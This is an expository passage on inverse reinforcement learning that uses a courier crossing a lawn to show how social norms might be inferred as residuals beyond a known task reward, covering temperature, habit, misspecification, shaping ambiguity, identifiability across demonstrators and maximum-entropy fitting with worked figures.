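Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the demonstrator's planner from data. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Someone who attributed this to a taste for short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a helpful machine might then delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

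Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This is not enough, because someone who always acts against her wishes is also consistent. The learner therefore either starts from a nearly optimal planner and adjusts it, or first sees some tasks whose rewards it knows. They tested both methods in random mazes with simulated demonstrators, some short-sighted, some over- or underconfident about risk, and some tempted by nearby rewards. They scored each method by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner earned when it pursued the inferred reward.

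| What the learner assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator is perfectly optimal | 67.0% |
| Demonstrator follows the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, with some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Planner learned, with neither | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row predicted behaviour best. When the demonstrator was optimal and the experimenters moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of actions, while the learner that started near optimal predicted 63.6%. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have favoured the learner whose reward was nearly useless.

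Learning the planner reduced accuracy, because a neural network can only approximate planning. With an optimal demonstrator, the version with known rewards scored 86.9%, while an exact planner that correctly assumed near-optimality scored 98.1%. No people took part in these tests.

Someone who knows R can supply the known rewards fairly easily, by learning how the courier decides on ordinary pavements and applying that to the garden. This works for general traits such as carelessness but not for habits, because the courier may have a habit at the garden gate and none on the pavement. Shah and colleagues themselves think people probably have different biases in different tasks.

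Observing more people also helps. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share one reward but look different distances ahead, like doctors who wean patients off ventilators at different speeds. In the softmax-like setting they analyse, if the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward reproduces the experts' behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may be the wrong one. With more than two experts, they found that some reward fitted the behaviour for only a small set of discount factors, so in many cases the data could determine both the reward and the discount factors. This approach assumes that all the experts want exactly the same thing, which would be false for couriers who share a norm about the grass but differ in whether they like shade.

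### Temperature

Even an observer who accepts the softmax rule has to know its temperature. For any two routes, the difference in total reward equals the temperature times the logarithm of the ratio of their shares. For the lawn against the right path, the residual is therefore

temperature × ln(0.10 / 0.30) − 2 = −1.10 × temperature − 2

This is −3.10 at temperature 1 and −4.20 at temperature 2. The lean to the left path doubles over the same change, from 0.69 to 1.39. As the temperature approaches zero, the lawn penalty falls towards 2 but never below it, which matches the bound from the weaker assumption.

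For ordinary IRL, this matters little. Skalse and Abate show that a wrong temperature multiplies the whole inferred reward by a positive constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and that it is the only misspecification of the softmax model with this guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds once R is subtracted from the inferred reward, because R stays in minutes while the inferred reward is rescaled. The residual then changes in shape as well as scale. Suppose that crossing the lawn at another house saves four minutes. A robot with a penalty of 3.10 crosses it, and a robot with a penalty of 4.20 goes round.

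The observer can determine the temperature by changing the task stakes by a known amount. Suppose both paths become longer, so that the shortcut saves 6 minutes instead of 2. At temperature 1, the lawn's total advantage over the right path is 6 − 3.10 = 2.90, and the odds that she crosses the lawn should be e^2.90, about 18 to 1. At temperature 2, the advantage is 6 − 4.20 = 1.80, which the softmax rule divides by 2, so the odds are e^0.90, about 2.5 to 1. In twenty choices, a courier at temperature 1 would cross about 19 times and one at temperature 2 about 14 times, so a few weeks of deliveries should distinguish the two temperatures.

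In general, the temperature equals the change in the task advantage divided by the change in log odds. If she preferred the lawn by 5 to 1, the log odds would have moved from −1.10 to 1.61, giving a temperature of 4 / 2.71 = 1.48 and a lawn penalty of 3.62.

With the temperature set to 1, the pavement choices gave a time penalty of 0.49 units per minute. They fit equally well if the time penalty is set to 1 unit per minute and the temperature is 1 / 0.49, or about 2. The lawn penalty in minutes is the same either way, because only the ratio of the time penalty to the temperature affects her choices.

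This calculation assumes that the lawn penalty stays the same when the stakes rise. If the residents forgive a courier who is badly pressed for time, the penalty shrinks at higher stakes, and the observer would mistake the extra crossings for a sign of low temperature. The temperature may also fall if people think harder when more depends on the choice. A third level of stakes offers a partial check, because the log odds of crossing should rise linearly with the saving if the penalty and temperature are fixed.

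### Habit as a default policy

The softmax rule has no place for habit. One way to add it is a *default policy* h, the probabilities with which she would choose if no route had any advantage over the others:

probability of action a in state s ∝ h(a|s) × exp(Q / temperature)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and Q is the total reward she expects from taking the action and carrying on from there. The formula comes from research on training artificial agents, and using it to model people is a convenient guess. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019) calls h the "default or habitual policy", and its agents earn reward minus a penalty for departing from that default.

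Since h equals exp(ln h), the formula can absorb it into the exponent:

h × exp(Q / temperature) = exp((Q + temperature × ln h) / temperature)

A habit therefore has the same effect as an extra reward of temperature × ln h. If the courier's default favours the left path over the right by 2 to 1, at temperature 1 the habit looks like a reward of ln 2 = 0.69, which equals the residual on the left path.

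Lengthening the left path cannot separate the preference from the habit. If the left path becomes d minutes longer than the right, a courier with a preference of 0.69 chooses it with odds of exp(0.69 − d), and one with the habit chooses it with odds of 2 × exp(−d). These odds are the same for every d, so repeating the experiment at a hundred gardens would not show an observer which courier this is.

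A change of temperature does separate the preference from the habit. If the temperature halves, the courier with the preference follows her reward more closely, and her odds of taking the left path rise to exp(0.69 / 0.5), or about 4 to 1. The habit does not depend on the temperature, so the odds for the courier with the habit stay at 2 to 1.

Removing the habit's cue, here the familiar gate, also separates the habit from a liking for the path. If the residents move the gate to another side of the garden, the habit may weaken while the liking remains.

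The same tests apply to the lawn, where the difference is larger. For habit alone to keep her off the grass, even though crossing it would save two minutes, her default would have to favour the right path over the lawn by about 22 to 1.

| Change | Left to right, if preference | Left to right, if habit | Lawn to right, if penalty | Lawn to right, if habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
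| Shortcut saves 6 minutes | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Temperature halves | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Habit's cue disappears | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 7.4 to 1 |

Nobody can set a courier's temperature directly, but the firm could try to lower it by giving her time to think and a map of the garden, or raise it by distracting her with phone calls. If distraction doubles the temperature, a preference for the left path weakens to 1.4 to 1, while a habit stays at 2 to 1. The observer can check whether the temperature changed by watching her choices on the ordinary pavements, where she should prefer a pavement that is one minute shorter by 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1 and by 7.4 to 1 at half that temperature. Careful thought may also weaken the habit, but the test still works because her odds for the left path would then fall below 2 to 1, whereas a preference would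 raise them towards 4 to 1.

Removing the cue without changing anything else is harder. A new gate may also change which path is shaded, and a new garden may belong to people who do not care about footprints, in which case a norm would disappear along with the habit. Neither test distinguishes a norm from a private taste. That requires other evidence, such as whether anyone disapproves.

All this depends on the formula being right. Suppose instead that the courier goes left without thinking on 30% of deliveries. On the other 70% she follows the softmax rule at temperature 1, with the same lawn penalty of 3.10 and no preference between left and right. Her overall shares are again 10% lawn, 60% left and 30% right. If the shortcut now saves 6 minutes, she nearly always crosses the lawn when she thinks, but she still goes left when she doesn't. She then takes the left path nearly 10 times as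 often as the right, where the default-policy formula predicts twice as often, so raising the stakes does reveal this courier's habit.

The way an engineer estimates h also matters. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) describes learning a default policy while hiding the current goal from it, so that it learns behaviour that is useful whatever the goal. This is a sensible way to train an agent. But if an engineer used it to estimate h from the courier's jobs with parcels, breakfast trays and garden waste, h would include keeping off the grass, because she does so on every job. Discarding h as habit would then discard the norm too.

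### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first proves that when actions vary continuously, as with steering, some demonstrator almost identical to the assumed one can mislead the learner by more than half of the largest possible error. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is an unlikely way for real people to differ from the model.

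They then show that under a condition called *strong log-concavity*, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition means that if raising some reward makes an option less popular, raising that reward further never makes the option popular again. They tested this with ten people steering a simulated spacecraft to a landing pad whose position the learner had to infer. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The estimated position improved steadily as more of the players' real behaviour was blended into the assumed model. However, inferring one position is much easier than inferring a set of norms.

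Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues assume the data single out one reward, which is rarely true, and leave it unclear how often log-concavity holds. They show that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the learner can end up with a reward almost unrelated to the true one. The same holds for errors about how actions lead to new states. Some changes to a reward cancel out exactly under one discount factor, so the learner cannot rule them out, however large they are. Under a slightly different factor they no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder grows with the size of the change, so it can be large.

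These are worst cases over all possible rewards. The courier's observer estimates only two numbers, for the lawn and the left path, so the estimated reward cannot contain huge terms that cancel out. An error of 0.1 in her temperature changes the lawn penalty by 0.11. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their results, provided the candidates still include the true reward.

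Hong and colleagues' guarantee has a more serious gap when the aim is to separate norms from habits, because it measures the model's error at the true reward, which the observer does not know. A softmax model without habit fits the courier's 10/60/30 split perfectly, so the fit cannot show whether the lean to the left is a habit. If it is, the inferred preference of 0.69 is entirely wrong.

Demonstrators who are still learning cause similar trouble. In simulations in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, 

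published in 2020, an observer who treated a learner as someone with settled behaviour gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%, though this improved as the learner settled down. Modelling the learning helped even when its details were wrong. With one learning rule, whose parameter was really 0.5, the observer gave the true reward at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8. A courier's first weeks on a round are therefore poor evidence of what she wants, unless the observer models how she learns the routes.

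The model should also allow for false beliefs. *Social Learning via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated observer that keeps its own beliefs about the world apart from those it attributes to the demonstrator. Such an observer could allow for a courier who takes the left path because she wrongly thinks it is shorter. It could not tell from her choices alone whether she has that belief or simply likes the path, but her response to a correct sign showing both walking times might reveal which, since the sign should change only the belief.

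A bias that the observer models correctly can even make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the risk. But the observer has to know that the person is an optimist, because an observer who assumes they are cautious will conclude that the reward was worth the risk of falling in.

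## What demonstrations can and cannot determine

Suppose the courier follows the softmax rule, and the observer knows her temperature and discount factor and has watched enough deliveries to know the exact probability of every action in every state. These assumptions remove the ambiguity between planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann described, but the observer still can't determine what the courier wants. An action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the observer can infer only the combined effect of the two from her choices.

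### One free number in every state

When a task has several steps, the softmax rule applies to Q, which combines the reward for the action itself with what she can expect afterwards:

Q(s, a) = reward(s, a) + γ × expected v(next state)

The *value* v(s) measures how good it is to be in state s. In the softmax model it equals the temperature times the logarithm of the rule's denominator, so the rule becomes

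temperature × log policy(a | s) = Q(s, a) − v(s)

Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for the reward gives

reward(s, a) = temperature × log policy(a | s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(next state)

The observer knows the policy but not v. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that v can assign any number to each state. For each choice of v, the formula gives exactly one reward, which produces the observed policy, and every reward that produces this policy comes from some choice of v. The theorem assumes a discount factor below 1 and a task that never ends. For tasks of fixed length, the same formula holds, but v may also change over time and must equal the known final reward at the last step.

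Counting gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves 10 numbers in the reward function undetermined, one per state.

The formula works because adding the same amount to the Q of every action in a state cancels out in the softmax rule, as adding a constant to all three routes did at the gate. According to *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026), demonstrations rank the actions within a state exactly but leave comparisons between states open. Economists reached the result before machine learning researchers did. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of how people choose over time, and shows that those models and softmax IRL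 are the same. Adding v(s) − γ × expected v(next state) to a reward is called *shaping*. It moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing behaviour in that environment.

Knowing the task reward R doesn't remove any of this freedom. The residual is

residual(s, a) = temperature × log policy(a | s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(next state) − R(s, a)

R is the same known number in every candidate, so subtracting it shifts them all by the same amount and rules none out. With 10 states, the observer still has 10 free numbers.

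An algorithm that reports a single reward has therefore chosen a v, even if its user didn't notice. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted, which amounts to making v constant. With v = 0 and temperature 1, the courier's reward at each step is the logarithm of her probability of taking it. After the gate she has only one way to go, so that probability is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Subtracting R, which is −1 per minute, leaves a residual of +1 for every later minute of walking. The lawn's total is ln 0.10 + 1 + 1 = −0.30 and the right path's is ln 0.30 + 1 + 3 = 2.80, so they still differ by 3.10. But an engineer who mistook this residual for a norm would conclude that people expect couriers to take longer, and a robot that used it in another garden would no longer avoid long paths.

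### Onto the lawn or off it

With the lawn penalty rounded to 3 and, as before, no discounting, residual A gives a penalty of 3 for stepping onto the lawn, and residual B gives the same penalty for stepping off it. Setting v to −3 on the lawn and 0 everywhere else turns A into B. Stepping on then adds 0 − (−3) = 3, which cancels A's penalty, and stepping off adds −3 − 0 = −3, which is B's penalty. Under B, someone standing on the lawn has yet to incur the penalty, so being there is worth 3 less than under A.

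Each norm is believable. The residents may object to trampled grass, which is A, or to mud that people carry from the lawn onto the path and doorstep, which is closer to B.

| Trip | Charge under A | Charge under B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to door, across the lawn | 3 | 3 |
| Gate to lawn and back to the gate | 3 | 3 |
| Gate to lawn, where the trip ends | 3 | 0 |
| Shed on the lawn to door | 0 | 3 |

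We cannot distinguish A from B by observing ordinary deliveries, however many we see, because every delivery that touches the grass goes on to the door. But suppose a customer puts a table on the lawn, 1.5 minutes from the gate, and accepts parcels either there or at the door, and the job ends when the robot puts the parcel down. With A, the robot scores −1.5 − 3 = −4.5 for using the table and −4 for taking the right path to the door, so it goes to the door. With B, it scores −1.5 for using the table, so it leaves the parcel there. If the residents care about the grass, the robot with B breaks their norm on every delivery, even though B fits the courier's behaviour perfectly.

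Along any trip, the terms that shaping adds cancel in pairs, leaving only v(start) − v(end). Demonstrations therefore determine how two trips compare if they share a start and an end. The courier's figures of 3.10 and 0.69 are comparisons of this kind, so shaping doesn't change them, and the firm can use either A or B in any garden where trips run from gate to door. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this into a general test. The test groups all the rewards that would have produced the same data and checks whether they all give the same result in the intended use. If they do, the ambiguity is harmless for that use. The paper's definition of shaping also covers the table on the lawn. It requires v to be zero wherever a task ends, so once trips can end on the lawn, v can't be −3 there, and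 A and B no longer differ only by shaping.

Skalse and colleagues identify another ambiguity, which they call *S′-redistribution*. If reward can depend on an action's outcome, one can move reward among the possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Suppose a courier who takes a wide parcel down a narrow path steps in the flower bed one time in ten. A penalty of 3 for each step in the flowers, which is a norm against the harm, predicts the same behaviour as a penalty of 0.3 for taking that path with that parcel, which is a norm against carelessness. For a clumsy robot that steps in the flowers half the time, the first penalty averages 1.5 and the second is still 0.3.

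Skalse and Abate use this to prove that, for a wide class of demonstrator models, a reward learned in one environment may have the wrong optimal policies when the dynamics change. They use reward shaping to reach the same conclusion for a change in the discount factor.

### What a second environment adds

A second demonstrator who discounts differently can help distinguish A from B. If the courier has a discount factor of 0.9 per minute and steps off the lawn a minute after stepping on, B has to charge 3 / 0.9 = 3.33 on exit to match A's charge of 3 on entry. For a colleague with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5, the charge on entry still counts as 3, but the charge on exit counts as only 1.67. She will therefore cross the lawn more often than the first courier would in the same position if the norm is B, but not if it is A.

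Cao and colleagues generalise this. If two demonstrators share a reward but differ in their discount factors, or face sufficiently different dynamics, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a condition that one can check by computer. Write T¹ₐ for the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the first demonstrator takes action a, T²ₐ for the same table for the second, and I for the identity matrix. For every action, put two blocks side by side,

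[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ | I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

and stack the results. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of columns that are independent of one another. There are 2|S| columns because each demonstrator has one free number per state. Each row belongs to a state and an action, and checks whether a shaping change for the first demonstrator could look the same as a shaping change for the second. A rank of 2|S| − 1 means that only one change passes every row, and that change adds the same constant to every reward.

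A garden with two states, path and grass, is small enough to write out in full. At each step a courier can stay where she is or move to the other state. The two couriers have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5.

| From | To | First courier: path | First courier: grass | Second courier: path | Second courier: grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Path | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Path | Grass | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 |
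| Grass | Path | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Grass | Grass | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The rank is 3, which equals 2 × 2 − 1, so this pair passes. If both couriers have a discount factor of 0.9, the last two columns repeat the first two, the rank falls to 2, and the pair fails.

Giving the courier a more urgent parcel falls under the failing case, because it changes R but leaves the dynamics and her discount factor alone. Any shaping change that fits the ordinary deliveries therefore fits the urgent ones too. Varying R can reveal her temperature, but no number of values can distinguish A from B. The table on the lawn can distinguish them because it changes where a trip may end, which is part of the dynamics. Given the choice between the table and the right path to the door, a courier at temperature 1 would use the table 38% of the time under A and 92% of the time under B.

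Demonstrations from environments with different dynamics can also fail to determine the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which a demonstrator in each environment earns 1 for being in the second state. Whichever action is taken, the next state is the first one with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, so the demonstrators' choices carry no information about the reward. If one action in one state is given a tiny effect, the rank condition holds, but the exact opposite of the true reward still explains both demonstrators almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do affect whether a robot stays in the second state, a robot with the opposite reward prefers to leave it.

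The rank condition thus gives only a yes or no answer, but the observer also needs to know how much data it will take. Suppose the observer wants to tell A from the version of B that matches it at a discount factor of 0.9, and each of the two couriers takes the lawn about 10% of the time and the right path about 30%. If the couriers' discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, the two hypotheses differ by 1.33 in the second courier's lawn penalty, and about 60 deliveries from each courier should reveal a gap that size at two standard errors. If the discount factors are 0.90 and 0.89, the pair still passes the rank test, but the gap is only 0.033 and the observer needs nearly 100,000 deliveries from each.

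Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with *principal angles*. The shaping changes in each environment form a subspace of the reward space, and the angles between two such subspaces measure how close a shaping change in one environment can be to a shaping change in the other. With large enough angles and accurate enough estimates, a reward learned from two demonstrators works under any dynamics. With one demonstrator, they can guarantee transfer only to dynamics close to the original. A robot with either A or B should therefore do well if the lawn is slightly slippery, but the guarantee doesn't cover the table. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for a learner that needs fewer demonstrations because it chooses which dynamics to see next.

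A single demonstrator can also supply the variation if their time is limited. Cao and colleagues show that in a task of known length with a known final reward, a reward that stays the same at every step can be identified up to a constant if the demonstrator has enough varied ways to move between states. Behaviour changes as the end approaches because less of the future remains to influence it. A courier whose shift ends at five, wherever she is, avoids B's charge if she is on the grass at that moment. Under B she would therefore cross more freely at one minute to five than earlier in her shift.

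Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, however many people the observer watches, when part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does. Rain is an example. The observer can add any bonus to the reward for each rainy minute, and the same choices would still be best for the courier, because nothing she does affects how much rain falls. This rarely matters, since a robot can't make it rain either. It would matter if the damp came from a lawn sprinkler that the couriers never touched but the robot could switch on.

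Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid with 400 states, where a random wind pushes the demonstrator. After four demonstrators in different winds, adding more did not narrow the set of candidate rewards. The recovered reward was wrong, but a policy trained on it was optimal in a wind that nobody had demonstrated in. Their general rule is that a reward transfers to a new environment if demonstrations there would not rule out any more candidates, which is a much weaker requirement than finding the true reward.

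### Settling it by assumption

Often the observer sees only one courier in one garden, with a single discount factor. The observer can then determine the free numbers only by assuming something about the reward, and each assumption rules out some kinds of norm.

If the residual depends only on the state, being on the grass can carry a penalty but stepping onto it or off it cannot, which rules out both A and B. For a crossing without a pause, the observer would replace them with a penalty of 1.5 for each of the two minutes on the lawn. R can take any form, because the observer knows it and can subtract it.

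The assumption isn't always enough. Cao and colleagues show that when actions have definite results, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are *linked*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such links connects them. The courier's garden doesn't meet this condition. Once she is on the lawn she can only go on, so the observer can't tell whether she minds the first minute or the second. If she can also stand still, every state is linked to the one after it, and the garden meets the condition. How readily she pauses on grass and on gravel then shows how she feels about a minute on each.

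The assumption that reward depends only on the state can be tested against the data. There is one equation for every action in every state but only one unknown per state, so often no state-only reward fits.

A state that records only the outcome leaves out norms about how a person got there. Someone can reach the front of a queue by waiting or by pushing in, and the state "at the front" is the same. Such a state also leaves out norms about manner, such as greeting the resident before handing over the parcel. The designer can add "pushed in" or "greeted" to the state, but only by guessing the norm beforehand.

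*Adversarial IRL* relies on the same assumption. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the machine's, and trains the machine's policy to produce steps that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. The classifier scores each step by adding a reward and a shaping term, and the shaping term is meant to absorb everything that should not transfer. Kang argues that this recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic results, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

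**One action with a known reward.** Economists usually assume they know the reward of one action in each state, called the *anchor*. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because the price of an engine is known. Kang proves that an anchor determines the whole reward, and calls it a normalisation and not a restriction, because any behaviour can be explained by some reward with that anchor. This holds in the original environment, but in any other environment the anchor's assumed reward has to be correct.

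Setting an anchor action's residual to zero everywhere excludes norms about that action, and if there is one, the error appears as invented norms about other actions. Suppose the courier's anchor is standing still, which seems a natural choice, and that nobody minds people crossing the lawn but loitering there brings a disapproval penalty of 1 per minute. Let the discount factor be 0.9. To make the residual for standing still on the lawn zero, the observer has to set v there to 10. The recovered residual then includes a penalty of 9 for stepping onto the grass and a reward of 10 for stepping off it. This predicts the courier's behaviour perfectly, but a robot asked to leave a parcel on the lawn would count a penalty of 9 for stepping onto the grass, which nobody minds.

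**A known average in every state.** Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want to predict, for example, how commuters with different preferences will re-route when a train line closes. They assume that every person's true reward satisfies

sum over actions a of μ(a | s) × reward(s, a) = g(s)

in every state s. Here μ is a fixed reference policy and g a fixed number for each state, and the observer chooses both in advance. One reward then remains for each person. The normalisation builds on *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which likewise uses it to pick a single member from the family that shaping generates.

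If g is zero and μ picks evenly among the available moves, the normalisation requires the courier's three residuals at the gate to average zero. If we ignore her lean to the left, a penalty of 3 for the lawn then becomes −2 for the lawn and +1 for each path. On the lawn her only move is to step off, so the residual for that move must be zero. The normalisation therefore excludes B, although no delivery gave evidence against it.

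Setting g to zero rules out states that are bad whatever one does there, but many norms concern such states. For example, a courier who has wandered into a resident's bedroom is doing something wrong whether she stands still, looks round or apologises. The normalisation can penalise only the act of entering. This works for a robot that would have to walk in, but it gives no answer for one that somebody switches on inside. An observer could instead give the bedroom a low g, but they would need to know how strongly people object to someone being there, which is most of the norm.

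**A short list of features.** The observer can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes on grass. Rolland and colleagues tested this on an economic model with 400 states, in which a firm decides how much to invest. The rank was 552, short of the 799 that identification requires, because the firm's productivity changes by itself. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three quantities from the firm's accounts, they recovered it exactly. For the courier, a list containing only "minutes on grass" and "minutes on the left path" would leave two numbers to estimate. But the list excludes any norm that nobody thought to include, and an observer who lists "steps onto grass" but not "steps off grass" has chosen A over B in making the list.

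Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the demonstrations and then treat it as the true one. These methods do not state the assumption behind that choice.

### Constants

Even the best of these results determines the reward only up to an added constant, and most authors treat that as harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat constants, like the choice of units, as a matter of how one writes a reward down. Scale is already settled here, because R is in minutes and the observer knows the temperature. They are right about constants in tasks that never end. Adding c to the reward at every step raises the discounted total by c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ) whatever the agent does, so its choices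 don't change.

If the agent's choices affect how long the task lasts, the argument fails. Over T steps, a constant c adds

c × (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ), or c × T if γ = 1

Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step encourages the agent to keep going, and adding a negative one encourages it to finish early. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, therefore describes constant shifts as harmless only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

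Demonstrations of fixed length cannot determine a constant added to each minute's reward, but that constant can change behaviour when the length varies. Suppose the observer learned the lawn penalty of 3 from shifts that always last 480 minutes. Adding −1 to every minute lowers the total of every possible shift by 480, so their ranking stays the same. If the firm then uses this reward for single deliveries, which end at the door, each minute scores −2 instead of −1. The two-minute route across the lawn scores −4 − 3 = −7 and the four-minute right path scores −8, so the robot crosses the lawn. With a constant of +1, each minute scores 0 and the robot has no reason to prefer a short path to a long one. With +1.2, each extra minute adds 0.2 to the total, and a robot that doesn't discount future rewards never arrives.

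An engineer can also introduce a constant when tidying up the residuals. The short-sighted method gave the courier a residual of +1 for every minute after the gate. An engineer who thinks norms should only be penalties might subtract 1 from every minute's residual to remove these bonuses. The routes' residuals become −2.30 for the lawn, −0.51 for the left path and −1.20 for the right. Adding R back gives totals of −4.30, −4.51 and −5.20, so a robot that takes the route with the highest total crosses the lawn on every delivery.

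The observer could have found this mistake by checking the courier's record. Her routes take 2 and 4 minutes, so a constant changes the shares that the softmax rule predicts. The tidied reward predicts that she takes the lawn 45% of the time, but she takes it 10% of the time. The data determine the constant when the demonstrator could choose between a longer and a shorter episode. If every episode was equally long, the observer also needs to see the demonstrator decide at least once whether to stop.

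## Estimating what the task reward leaves unexplained

The courier has only three routes, so the observer could find the residuals with one subtraction per route. In a larger task, most trajectories never appear in the record, and a route that nobody took has no log ratio, so the observer has to estimate a few weights from all the demonstrations together. The method depends on whether the observer has a formula for the task reward R, a robot policy that already does the task, or only a supervisor who steps in when something goes wrong.

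### Fitting weights while R stays fixed

The standard method for an observer who can write R down is *maximum-entropy IRL*. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) credits its principle to papers by Ziebart and colleagues from 2008 and 2010. The method applies the softmax rule to whole trajectories and treats the residual as a weighted sum of features. Two features are enough for the courier. One is 1 if a trip crosses the lawn and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for the left path. At temperature 1,

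P(route) = exp(R + θ·f) ÷ Z(θ)

Here f is the list of features, θ·f is the sum of each feature times its weight, and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all routes. The best weights make the record as probable as possible, so the observer maximises the average log-likelihood per delivery:

L(θ) = observed average of (R + θ·f) − log Z(θ)

The gradient, which gives the direction in which L rises fastest, has a simple form:

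gradient = observed average of f − average of f that the model predicts

R is a constant, so it drops out of the first term. It remains in the second because the model's predictions depend on R. The weights therefore have to account only for behaviour that speed does not explain.

With both weights at zero, the model predicts that the courier crosses the lawn on 79% of deliveries and takes the left path on 11%. She actually crosses the lawn on 10% and takes the left path on 60%. The gradient is 0.10 − 0.79 = −0.69 for the lawn and 0.60 − 0.11 = +0.49 for the left path. If the observer adds each gradient to its weight and repeats, the estimates change as follows.

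| Steps taken | Lawn weight | Left weight | Predicted lawn / left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 79% / 11% / 11% |
| 1 | −0.69 | +0.49 | 58% / 26% / 16% |
| 6 | −1.96 | +1.16 | 20% / 61% / 19% |
| Many | −3.10 | +0.69 | 10% / 60% / 30% |

The procedure reaches the same residuals as subtraction, but it takes several dozen steps, and the left weight overshoots on the way. A learner that stopped once both gaps were below 0.2 would report a lawn penalty of 1.69, little more than half the correct value. Because the weights start at zero, stopping early tends to make a norm look weaker than it is.

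At the maximum, the model's average features equal the observed ones. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) states this matching condition for IRL in general and points out that a reward of zero everywhere can also explain the behaviour. Under the softmax rule with R fixed, a residual of zero cannot explain it, because it predicts 79% of deliveries on the lawn. Of all the distributions of deliveries over the routes that match the observed averages, the fitted model is the closest to the 79/11/11 split of someone who cares only about speed. Closeness here means *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

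After 100 deliveries, the standard error is about 0.37 for the lawn penalty and 0.22 for the lean to the left. If she never crosses the lawn in 100 deliveries, the gradient stays negative at any penalty and the weight falls without limit, so the record supports only a lower bound on the penalty. Her true share of crossings is probably below 3%, so if a third of her trips take the right path, the penalty is probably at least 2 + ln(33/3) = 4.4. Software that reports a finite weight in this case has usually added a preference for small weights, which largely determines the number.

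Leaving out a feature distorts the estimates for the others. If the observer leaves out the left-path feature, the model has to give each path 45%, and the lawn penalty becomes 2 + ln(45/10) = 3.50. The omission is easy to spot here because she actually takes the two paths 60% and 30% of the time, so it helps to check averages that the model was not fitted to match.

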